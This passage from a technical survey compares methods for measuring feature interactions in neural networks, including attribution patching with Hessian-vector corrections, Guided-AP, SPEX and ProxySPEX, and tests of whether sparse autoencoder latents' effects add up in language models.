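The methods that stop interaction credit from being assigned to the diagonal take even more computation. Sum of Powers, for example, measures how a feature's integrated gradient changes as other features join the coalition. For one of 100 features, adding the other 99 one at a time in a single order creates 100 coalitions with 50 backward passes each, or 5,000 in total. Repeating this for all 100 features takes 500,000 backward passes with one order per feature, and a reliable average needs many orders.

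### A timing comparison from 2020

Janizek and colleagues measured the time needed to compute all pairwise interactions for 1,000 examples. They used a five-layer network with 128 units per layer, softplus activations, and 5, 50 or 500 inputs. For comparison, they estimated the Shapley interaction index using 200 random samples. That computation did not finish for 500 inputs, and they estimated it would have taken 1,000 hours.

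This works out at an hour per example because 500 inputs form 124,750 pairs, and taking 200 samples per pair with four runs each requires about 100 million runs. Integrated Hessians with 50 points would take 25,000 Hessian-vector products. The method was slower than several simpler methods when there were few inputs but became faster than them as the number grew.

The result is old, and the network is tiny, with roughly 130,000 weights at its largest. The test also used a basic estimator that handles each pair separately, so the result is weak evidence of how well newer sampling methods would do. Coalitions don't depend on one another, so a program can process them in batches, although Janizek and colleagues describe the many separate forward passes as hard to run in parallel. The measured hours are therefore a poor guide to running times on current hardware and software. The underlying counts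 stay useful longer because they depend only on the method and the number of inputs.

### More latents than dimensions

Superposition requires more computation because it increases the number of players. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions per position, so using neurons as players gives 768 players and about 295,000 pairs. The autoencoder with 49,152 latents mentioned earlier gives 64 times as many players and about 1.2 billion pairs. A catalogue of interactions for the whole model would have to cover every pair.

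On a single input, the number of active latents matters more than the total number of latents. If 100 latents are active at a position, a game with a zero baseline has 100 players, fewer than the 768 neurons. The sparsity that lets a network store so many features also keeps the game small. With the mean as the baseline, however, an inactive latent usually differs from its baseline value, so nearly all 49,152 latents become players.

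Integrated Hessians has a partial remedy in that case, because all the feature directions lie in the same d-dimensional space. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix W with d rows and n columns. The matrix of second derivatives for the features is then

WᵀHW.

H has only d rows and columns, so the rank of this matrix is at most d, however large n is. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane add up to zero, so w₃ = −w₁ − w₂ and H w₃ = −H w₁ − H w₂. We can therefore compute all three rows with two HVPs instead of three.

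Computing all of H takes at most d HVPs at each point. Averaging H over the path with the weight s(−ln s) gives a single matrix H̄, and multiplying H̄ by the feature directions gives every pair's value without running the network again. When n is larger than d, this reduces the number of HVPs from nk to dk. For all 49,152 latents at one position in GPT-2 small, 50 points would take 38,400 HVPs instead of about 2.5 million.

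The saving disappears when at most d latents differ from their baselines. With 100 active latents and a zero baseline, computing one HVP per latent takes 100 HVPs per point, fewer than the 768 needed for one per dimension. Working across positions doesn't help either, because each position adds its own dimensions. If the 10,000 latents come from 100 positions with 100 active latents each, the activations have 76,800 dimensions, so one HVP per latent still takes less compute.

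Exact Shapley values allow no comparable reduction in computation. The vectors for all the coalitions also lie in d dimensions, but there can be 2ⁿ different vectors, and a nonlinear network can produce a different output for each.

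## Which cheaper approximations run on large language models, and what do they give up?

A complete account of how features interact has an entry for every pair. Methods that run on language models with billions of parameters save compute by omitting most of these entries or by replacing the features with fewer, larger units. The choice of what to omit matters for features in superposition, because their overlap can produce many weak interactions instead of a few strong ones.

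### Keeping the curvature along one patch

To find the error in attribution patching, Zhang and Wang write the true effect of replacing an activation a with a + δ as a Taylor series of the output M:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the patched activation, so the second term measures how much the slope changes along the patch. Φ stands for the higher-order terms. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives Hδ, and half of its dot product with δ is the second term. Zhang and Wang call adding this term to the estimate the HVP correction.

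In the two-feature example, removing feature 1 lowers the output from 3.2 to 1, a change of −2.2. The slope with respect to f₁ is 3.2 and δ is −1, so attribution patching gives an estimate of −3.2. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1 and brings the estimate to the exact value, −2.2.

The correction is exact only for quadratic outputs. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch δ, the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, which is tiny for small patches but can be large for big ones. For example, if M(a) = 1/(1 + a) and the patch moves a from 0 to 3, the true change is −0.75. The slope alone predicts −3, and adding the correction gives +6, which is further off and has the wrong sign.

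Multi-step HVP deals with large patches by dividing them into K equal steps and applying the correction at the start of each:

Σ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H(aₖ) (δ/K)], where aₖ = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

Each of the K steps has an error bound 1/K³ times as large, so the total bound shrinks by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate for 1/(1 + a) is −0.58.

Zhang and Wang found that correcting with only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, which takes less compute, produced errors above 750%. The curvature of the whole network exceeded this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66 across three models and had almost no correlation with it (0.04). Most of the network's curvature comes from how later layers respond to the patch, so a correction has to differentiate through those layers.

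### Results from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested five model families on three tasks: indirect-object identification, Greater-Than, and factual completion. In indirect-object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In Greater-Than, it gives the end year of a war, which must be later than the start year. To measure error, they averaged it over the five components with the largest true effects and divided by the range of true effects.

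| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

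Pythia-410M behaves like the 1/(1 + a) example. Its patches are so large that a single step overshoots, and taking more steps removes most of the resulting error. On factual completion, the correction hardly helps, even with five steps. The benefit also depends on where the patch is applied. Across models, one step cut the typical error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons patched after it, where the output is already close to linear.

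In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of the circuit. The HVP correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Such gains occur near the cut-off between the heads researchers keep and those they discard. Across all 144 heads, the correction barely changes the rank correlation with the true effects, which goes from 0.568 to 0.567.

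As a baseline, Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients separately for each head, moving that head's activation along its patch while holding the rest fixed. With ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task (one graphics processor running for 25 days). They call this baseline infeasible for the larger models, on which one-step HVP took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

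Using per-head integrated gradients as the baseline overstates how much compute the HVP correction saves, because exact activation patching needs only one forward pass per head, or 1,024 per prompt. Per-head integrated gradients takes at least ten times as much compute as the exact patching it approximates. It would be a reasonable choice only if one also wanted to know how the effect builds up along the patch.

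On the nine tasks with smaller models, five-step HVP and ten-point integrated gradients use the same number of backward passes. They tied on seven tasks, and HVP did better on two. Zhang and Wang also report that five-step HVP did better than 35-point integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with less than a third of the computation. But integrated gradients had a lower error there with ten points (17.26%) than with 35 (18.47%), although in theory more points should bring it closer to the exact effect. An error that stays near 18% suggests that something besides the number of steps limits both methods in this case, perhaps numerical precision or a mismatch between the derivative and the measured patch.

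### Deciding which estimates to trust

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning sign. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A score near 0 means the slope hardly changes along the patch, while a score near 1 means curvature could cancel or double the estimate. For feature 1 in the two-feature example, R is 1/3.2, or about 0.31. This equals the true error as a fraction of the estimate, because the output has no higher-order terms. The misjudged head in GPT-2 has a score of 1.32.

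On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two thirds of those flags were false alarms. A high score is therefore a reason to check a component, not proof that its estimate is wrong.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. On GPT-2, with a threshold of 0.1, this captured 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with a reported 28% of the compute. However, computing the score already requires δᵀHδ, and adding half of that value to the estimate takes almost no further computation. The workflow saves compute only if the high-scoring components go on to a more compute-intensive method, such as multi-step HVP or an exact patch, or if the scores come from a shared calculation that takes less compute.

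### One product for every component

Zhang and Wang describe a shared calculation, but it changes what the correction measures. Their algorithm treats one component at a time. Their discussion of cost instead describes a single HVP that covers all components at once, from which they read off each one's correction. The entry for component i is then

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, with the sum running over every other component j.

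The sum consists of interactions, which aren't part of the effect of patching i alone. In the two-feature example, the entry for feature 1 is 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. Adding half of that changes the estimate from −3.2 to −1.6, but the effect of removing feature 1 alone is −2.2. The −1.6 is feature 1's integrated gradient with the sign reversed, because the shared calculation removes both features together and assigns half of their interaction to each.

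Separate products avoid this mixing but leave out the interactions. The corrected effects of removing feature 1 and feature 2 are −2.2 each, which add up to −4.4, but removing both changes the output by −3.2. The difference of 1.2 is the interaction. Separate products also take two backward passes per head, or 2,048 per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes.

Another approach uses random signs to average out the interactions. Zhang and colleagues multiply each component's patch by +1 or −1 at random, compute the shared product and repeat. Over many repeats the cross terms average to zero, leaving only the component's own curvature, but in any single repeat they add noise. For the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task, the noise in one repeat was typically about 77 times the head's own curvature. With a sample of 32 heads, it was about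 6 times. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal for all 1,152 heads would take about 77², or roughly 6,000, products per prompt, more than the 1,152 needed to compute one for each head.

That ratio is high partly because a head's own curvature can be close to zero. Even so, a typical head's combined interactions with the other heads, which a head-by-head correction ignores, were much larger than the curvature that the correction adds.

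### The missing quarter in integrated Hessians

Zhang and Wang report that integrated Hessians did worse than five-step HVP on all nine smaller tasks, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. They attribute this to integrated Hessians multiplying δᵀHδ by 1/4, when a Taylor correction needs 1/2. Both fractions are correct, because integrated Hessians and a Taylor correction describe different quantities.

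The Taylor correction starts from the slope at a. If the slope changes at a constant rate along the patch, its average is halfway between the first and last slopes, which is why the correction has a factor of 1/2. Integrated Hessians weights the second derivative at a fraction s of the path by s(−ln s), which integrates to 1/4. The remaining 1/4 of that 1/2 factor comes from the first-derivative term of the diagonal cell, which averages the slope along the path instead of taking it at the start.

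When feature 1 is removed from the two-feature example, the averaged slope is 2.7 instead of 3.2, so the first-derivative term is −2.7. The second-derivative term adds 2/4 = 0.5, for a total of −2.2. The complete cell is therefore exact, as completeness requires when only one component changes.

Starting from the slope at a and adding only the second-derivative term gives −3.2 + 0.5 = −2.7, which corrects half of the error. This is the version that fits Zhang and Wang's explanation. They also give the weight as 2t(1 − t), which integrates to 1/3 and would give −2.53. Neither version is the full method, so Zhang and Wang's comparison is a fair test of a shortened formula but not of integrated Hessians.

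### Measuring a few effects exactly

Guided-AP, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, is another way to correct attribution patching, and it needs no second derivatives. It measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors it finds to adjust the other estimates.

This works if the errors have something in common, as they do for squared length. When attribution patching estimates the effect of removing a feature with coefficient fᵢ, its estimate is too low by fᵢ², which is never negative. Suppose four features have coefficients of 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the errors are 1, 1, 1 and 9. Adding the median error of 1 to every estimate corrects the first three, and an exact measurement corrects the fourth, which has the largest error. The method uses the median because adding the mean error of 3 would make three estimates worse to improve the fourth.

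On a single prompt, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses 64 on a sample spread evenly across large and small estimates, shifts all unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the other 192 on the largest remaining estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to make exact measurements of the largest estimates. The reduction was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

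The shift has to be calculated from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues used the 256 largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because estimation errors for components with large effects differ from those for the rest.

They also timed several methods on Gemma-2-9B. The error below is for the indirect-object task and equals the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

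| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Five-step HVP on 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact measurements, although the measurements ran in batches and the HVPs ran one after another. Most of the error in the HVP rows and the exact-check row comes from the 14,080 neurons that these methods don't correct, so the rows' similar errors don't mean that HVP is inaccurate for the neurons it does correct. Only Guided-AP adjusts the other 14,080.

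Errors also recur across prompts of the same task, so measurements on some prompts can correct estimates of a component's average effect on others. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models, without any measurements on the new prompts. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the measured cases were unrepresentative. Where the correction helped, it was projected to start saving computation after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

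Guided-AP seems the better choice for estimating the isolated effects of many components. It doesn't show why a particular estimate is wrong, because it applies the same adjustment to all the unmeasured neurons in a layer. Like HVP, it estimates the effect of patching each component alone, so it doesn't measure interactions between components.

### Assuming that most interactions are zero

To find interactions among hundreds of players, one can assume that only a few matter and design the runs to locate them. *SPEX* (2025) does this for the inputs of language models. It treats the model as a function of which inputs are present, runs it with various inputs masked, and recovers the large terms of a Boolean Fourier transform:

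v(S) = Σ F(T) (−1)^|S ∩ T|, with the sum running over every set T of players.

Each coefficient F(T) is added when an even number of the features in T are present and subtracted when an odd number are. In the two-feature example, the coefficients are 1.3 for the empty set, −0.8 for each feature and 0.3 for the pair. When both features are present, the total is 1.3 − (−0.8) − (−0.8) + 0.3 = 3.2.

Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients. A term for a set with an even number of members is the same when everyone is present as when nobody is, so it adds no credit. A term for an odd set changes by −2F(T), and its members share that change equally:

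φᵢ = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|, with the sum running over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

For feature 1, this gives −2 × (−0.8) = 1.6, as before. For the pair, 4 × 0.3 recovers the interaction of 1.2.

Computing all 2ⁿ coefficients one by one would save no computation. *SPEX* derives its algorithm from sparse Fourier transforms, which avoid this by mixing coefficients together and then separating them.

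1. Put the players in, say, ten groups whose members are always present or absent together, and run all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of groups. This yields 1,024 sums of coefficients. If only a few hundred coefficients are nonzero, many of the sums contain just one of them.
2. Find out which set each lone coefficient belongs to by repeating the runs with some players switched. The coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of the set's members. To identify one player among 1,000, number the players in binary and switch, in each repeat, all those with a 1 in a particular digit. Ten repeats are enough. Larger sets need more elaborate codes.
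3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the sums produced by other groupings. This can leave further sums with a single coefficient, which step 2 can then identify.

*SPEX* uses Fourier coefficients rather than Harsanyi dividends because dividends amplify noise. The dividend of a ten-player set adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of 0.01 in the outputs grow to an error of about 0.32. A Fourier coefficient averages the outputs, which reduces the errors. But some simple interactions need many Fourier coefficients. The neuron that responds only when three features are all present has one nonzero dividend but eight Fourier coefficients of ±1/8, and an equivalent neuron for ten features has 1,024. The assumption that few coefficients are nonzero therefore best suits interactions among small sets.

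*SPEX* reports that the published transform failed on all its problems without modification. It leaves the theory of the modified version to later work, so only experiments support the method's reliability. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX handles up to about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for an earlier package that computes several interaction indices.

*ProxySPEX* needs fewer runs because it also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three inputs interact, some of the pairs and single inputs among them probably matter too. It runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and fits the outputs with boosted decision trees, which are many small trees added together. Each tree involves only a few inputs, so the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees are easy to compute without running the language model again. *ProxySPEX* reports using a tenth as many runs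 as *SPEX* and reconstructing the model's output about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately. The paper also applies the method to attention heads.

Trees built one split at a time are likely to miss an XOR. The average output is the same whether the first input is on or off, so splitting on that input alone doesn't improve the fit. The XOR's Fourier transform has only two nonzero coefficients, 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for the pair, so *SPEX* should find it easily.

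Sparse interactions are plausible for words, since "not" changes the meaning of only a few neighbours, but less plausible for features in superposition. Suppose 100 latents are active with a coefficient of 1, every pair overlaps by 0.03 in absolute value, and the output is squared length. Each of the 4,950 pairs then has an interaction of ±0.06. If the signs are random, the interactions mostly cancel and change the output by about 4, compared with the 100 that the latents produce on their own. If all the overlaps are positive, the interactions add 297. A method that keeps only the few largest interactions would do well with random signs but would miss most of the output when all the overlaps are positive.

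### Using the Hessian only to find groups

A search can also use second derivatives to choose which players to examine together, then score the groups with a different method. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers, where the players are pixels.

The method divides the image into regions with a segmentation model and starts a group from the pixel in each region with the largest integrated gradient. One row of the Hessian gives the strength of that pixel's interactions with all the others. The method adds pixels whose entries are above 0.5 to the group, and if the group is still small, it continues the search from the new members. A group has at most 2,000 or 3,000 members, depending on the dataset, and the default is five groups per image. The method then scores each group by moving the image from a baseline to its actual pixels and averaging the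 slope of the output in the direction of subsets of the group.

This method needs only a few rows of the Hessian, but it is still slow. On four classifiers with ImageNet photographs, it took an average of 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with 0.25 seconds or less for integrated gradients. The time increases with the number of groups. On the VGG classifier with bird photographs, one group took 15.8 seconds and nine took 35.6. Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to vision transformers, so it is further from use on language models than the other methods here.

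The search keeps only positive entries of the Hessian, so it would skip the interaction of −0.5 between the overlapping features in the earlier three-direction example. The scores use the absolute value of the slope, so they don't show whether a group raises or lowers the output. Reversing the sign of the output leaves the scores unchanged, which contradicts the claim that they are linear.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe the scores as estimates of Harsanyi dividends, but their formula sums over subsets without the alternating signs needed to isolate an interaction. For the output x₁ + x₂, the pair's dividend is zero, but its score is positive. The scores therefore mix the pixels' individual effects with their interactions.

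H-Sets outperformed five other methods at finding pixels whose removal hurt the classifier. On VGG with ImageNet, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.13 for integrated gradients. It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from the Hessian. Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 barely changed the result on MobileNet, but choosing the starting pixels at random lowered the score on ResNet from 0.26 to 0.17.

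For latents, HVPs are useful for finding which interactions to measure. One HVP from a latent of interest gives its signed interactions with every other active latent. Measuring the interactions with the five strongest partners exactly would then take only 12 runs: one with the full activation, one with the chosen latent removed, and two with each partner removed, with and without the chosen latent.

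### Making the players few and coarse

Exact calculation becomes possible again when there are few enough players. An attention head has three natural ones, its query, key and value channels. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see, and these comparisons determine how much of each position's value it passes on. A player can be treated as present when its channel carries activations from the original prompt and absent when it carries those from a contrasting prompt, which gives eight coalitions.

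Suppose a head attends to two positions, one of which holds the answer. It puts a weight of 0.98 on that position if the query and key are both present, and 0.5 otherwise. The value is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the output is the weight times the value. The output is 0.5 with the value alone, still 0.5 with either the query or the key added, and 0.98 with all three. The dividends are therefore 0.5 for the value and 0.48 for all three together, which give Shapley values of 0.66 for the value and 0.16 each for the query and key.

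Superposition causes no difficulty in this game because each player is a whole vector in its own channel, so we don't have to separate overlapping directions. But the query matters here because some feature in it matches some feature in the key, and we can't tell from the result which features those are. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 possible matches.

Treating heads as players raises the number of players again, to 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Exact Shapley values are then infeasible to compute, but we can approximate them by assuming that no interaction involves more than two heads. This requires running the network with no heads, with each head alone, and with each pair of heads, which takes 1 + 144 + 10,296 = 10,441 runs for GPT-2 small and 524,801 for Llama-3.1-8B.

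Hessian-vector products (HVPs) are worth the compute when measuring all the cross terms. Zhang and Wang say the compute needed to do this exactly grows with the square of the number of components. But an HVP along one head's patch gives that head's cross terms with all the others, so 1,024 HVPs cover every pair of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Each HVP takes about as much compute as 15 exact measurements, so the full set is equivalent to about 15,000 runs instead of more than 500,000. HVPs describe only the curvature at one point, so, like the one-step correction, they can miss an interaction that appears further along the patch.

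Ignoring interactions among three or more heads can cause large errors. In the query, key and value example, a list that stopped at pairs would leave out 0.48 of the 0.98. If three heads are redundant, so that any one of them is enough to produce an output of 1, each head has a dividend of 1 and each pair has −1. The pairwise prediction for all three is then 3 − 3 = 0. With four such heads it is 4 − 6 = −2, though the true output is 1 in both cases.

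| Method | Cost | What it estimates | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | two forward passes and one backward pass | effect of each patch, from the slope | curvature and interactions |
| One-step HVP | one HVP per component | effect of each patch, to second order | interactions; accuracy on large patches |
| Five-step HVP | five HVPs per component | effect of each patch, along its path | interactions |
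| Guided-AP | 256 exact runs per layer and one gradient | effect of each patch | interactions; causes of individual errors |
| *SPEX* | about ten times the runs of *ProxySPEX* | largest Fourier coefficients | widespread weak interactions |
| *ProxySPEX* | masked runs and a fit of decision trees | interactions in the fitted trees | interactions without a hierarchy, such as XOR |
| H-Sets | 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image | scores for groups of pixels | signs; the split between separate and joint effects |
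| Query, key and value game | eight runs per head | exact Shapley values for three channels | features within each channel |
| Pairs of heads | 10,441 runs for GPT-2 small | interactions between two heads | interactions among three or more heads |

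## What have tests on trained networks shown about interacting features?

A single gradient usually gives a good prediction of the effect of removing one sparse autoencoder latent from a language model. Predictions are less reliable when several latents are removed at once, especially in early layers. Most of the evidence comes from studies published in 2026, and it concerns how well simple sums predict joint effects, not which attribution method is best.

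### One latent at a time

Zhang and Wang applied attribution patching to latents in layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, using autoencoders with 24,576 latents and 50 prompts from the indirect-object task. Even without the HVP correction, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the measured effects, at 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. The correction cut the average error by 81.5% in layer 5 and 85.5% in layer 9, but the errors were already small. In layer 9, the average error fell from 0.00067 to 0.00010.

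Attribution patching did much worse on attention heads in the same model, and one likely reason is that patching a latent usually makes a smaller change than patching a head. The error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the change. Suppose 100 latents each contribute δ/100 to a patch δ, along a direction in which the output curves. The second-order term for the whole patch is ½δᵀHδ. Each latent's second-order term is 1/10,000 of that, so the 100 terms together make up 1%, and interactions between pairs of latents make up the other 99%. Zhang and Wang patched latents one at a time, which leaves out these interactions, so accurate estimates for single latents don't show that interactions are small.

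Gradients also predict single removals much better than the statistics often used to find latents. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compare gradient attributions with linear probes, which fit the output to a latent's coefficient across many prompts. A probe measures association, so it can assign an effect to a latent that has none on the output. In their simplest example, two activations always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. Shapley values with a conditional baseline have the same fault.

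Guo and colleagues tested latents in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to eleven tasks. Gradients predicted the direction of the change from removing a latent in 91% to 97% of cases, while probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the last token, so they predict no effect for a latent active only on earlier tokens. On three of the four models, about a third of the selected latents had a non-negligible gradient attribution but a probe prediction near zero.

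The difference can change which latents a researcher chooses. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent in Gemma-2-9B that one discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. One backward pass came close to predicting both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

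They also steered the models by adding latents' directions to the activations. For small additions, the median ratio of the measured effect to the gradient estimate was 1.00 on all four models. At a latent's largest observed coefficient, the gradient estimate still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half for most of them. First-order attribution therefore works for a single latent at a natural strength but becomes unreliable well beyond it.

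### Do the effects of latents add up?

Ma and colleagues tested this directly on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. On each prompt they took the 16 most active latents and ran the model on 384 random coalitions, keeping each latent with probability 1/2 and everything else in the activation fixed. They fitted a sum with one number per latent to 256 of the coalitions and used it to predict the output for the other 128. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is

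SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best sum / variance of the output across coalitions.

A residual of 0 means that the latents' effects add up perfectly. On six tasks, at one fairly late layer per model, the median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so a sum explained at least 92% of the variance. The residual was usually larger in earlier layers. On a name-copying task, Mistral-7B's residual was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. On a number-comparison task, Llama-3.1 8B's residual reached 0.32 at layer 8. An early latent's effect passes through more nonlinear layers before reaching the output, which probably explains part of the trend.

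SAR₁ can be low even when interactions are large. The best additive fit assigns each latent its Banzhaf value, which is its average marginal contribution over all coalitions and already includes half of each of its pair interactions. In the two-feature example, the outputs of the four coalitions are 0, 1, 1 and 3.2, and the best additive fit predicts −0.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 2.9. Each prediction is off by 0.3, so the mean squared error is 0.09. Dividing by the variance of 1.37 gives an SAR₁ of 0.066. This is within the range that Ma and colleagues found, although the interaction accounts for 1.2 of the output of 3.2.

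With more players, the residual can stay low even when interactions make up more of the output. Suppose the output is again squared length, and 16 features each have a coefficient of 1 and overlap by 0.1 with each other. The features produce 16 on their own and the 120 pairs add 24, so interactions make up 60% of the output of 40. SAR₁ is only 0.012 because all the interactions have the same sign, so raising every feature's number accounts for nearly all of them. Single removals again count every interaction twice, so they add up to 64.

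In late layers, adding up one number per latent can therefore predict the output of a typical coalition. That number can be a Shapley or Banzhaf value, but generally not the effect of removing the latent from the full activation or adding it to an empty one.

Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. An equal number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less, so pairs are a sensible place to look for what the sum misses. On three tasks in Mistral-7B, pairs recovered 76% to 83% of what the sum missed at layer 24, but only 34% to 53% at layer 8.

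The true shares are probably higher, because the model with pairs has 137 numbers to fit from 256 coalitions. Least-squares fitting adds error of its own, and the usual formula puts the measured residual at about

1 + 137/(256 − 137 − 1) ≈ 2.2

times the true one. The reported figures fit this explanation. With 192 coalitions instead of 256, the residual was 66% higher, and the formula predicts an increase of 64%. Interactions among three or more latents may therefore be less than half as important as the measured residual suggests.

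Ma and colleagues also checked whether the choice of players matters. They repeated the test with the 16 contributions replaced by random mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same total. The original latents had a lower SAR₁ in all 18 combinations. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 for the latents, 0.120 for the mixtures) but negligible for number comparison in the same model (0.065 and 0.066). The latents are better players than random mixtures of themselves, though another dictionary might provide better ones.

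Steering gave a different result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, added random subsets of them to the model's activations and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Summing a separate effect for each direction left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. The directions belong to different layers, so the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Accuracy also changes in jumps, when the model's top-ranked answer changes. Either could produce interactions, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes from the effect of adding directions instead of removing latents.

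### Predicting joint removals from single ones

An attribution graph is meant to show how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. Each entry is the slope of a later latent's score with respect to an earlier latent's coefficient. A researcher can predict the effect of removing several latents by adding up their entries, which assumes that the latents don't interact in their effect on the next layer.

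Li tested this on Pythia-70M with TopK autoencoders. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection of latents. On a public pair of autoencoders, its predictions of the effect of removing one latent had a median error of 74% of the true change. Selecting latents again after predicting their scores reduced the error to 12%, and from 84% to 5% on autoencoders that Li trained.

The improvement shrank as Li removed more latents together. On Li's own autoencoders, the error of the summed predictions rose to 29% for two latents and 46% for 16. Integrated gradients computed along the joint removal, followed by the same selection step, had errors of at most 0.4% with five derivative evaluations. Both methods selected latents again, so the difference comes from slopes that change as the latents are removed together. Some of that change would occur if each latent were removed alone, but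 the low error for single removals suggests that much of it comes from interaction.

This version of integrated gradients needs a new path for every group, so it can't reuse stored effects. Exact removal may be simpler. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the next block took 2.9 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, while building and applying Li's improved graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

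Errors also build up when predictions pass through more than one autoencoder. Li predicted the change in a middle layer's latents, rebuilt the activation from them and continued to a third layer. The median error at the third layer was 88% with the original selection and 100% with the new one. Passing the full change in the activation through both blocks reduced the error to 5%. Rebuilding the activation leaves out the change in the reconstruction error, so a second-order method that spans several layers should differentiate through the activations themselves.

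### Latents that meet at a neuron

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder whose latents reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses one to look for interactions at individual neurons. Its measure of interaction comes from compact proofs, which guarantee an upper bound on a model's loss with less computation than running the model on every input. The paper's proof replaces each layer of neurons with a sum of functions that each depend on one latent, and the error from this replacement is the measure of interaction.

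At each neuron, the proof keeps the latent with the largest input and counts the inputs of all the others as error. If latent i has the largest input to neuron k, its interaction with latent j is, up to a constant,

(length of neuron k's output weights) × |input from latent j to neuron k|.

The model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small network that writes children's stories, and the crosscoder had 1,536 latents. On average, the largest latent supplied 30% of the total absolute input to a neuron, so most neurons respond to a mixture of latents. Penalising the other inputs during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase.

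The penalty also let the largest latent preserve more performance on its own. In the second layer, keeping only that latent at each neuron and token preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered when the penalty was moderate, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder. How much latents share neurons therefore depends partly on how the dictionary is trained, even when the model is unchanged.

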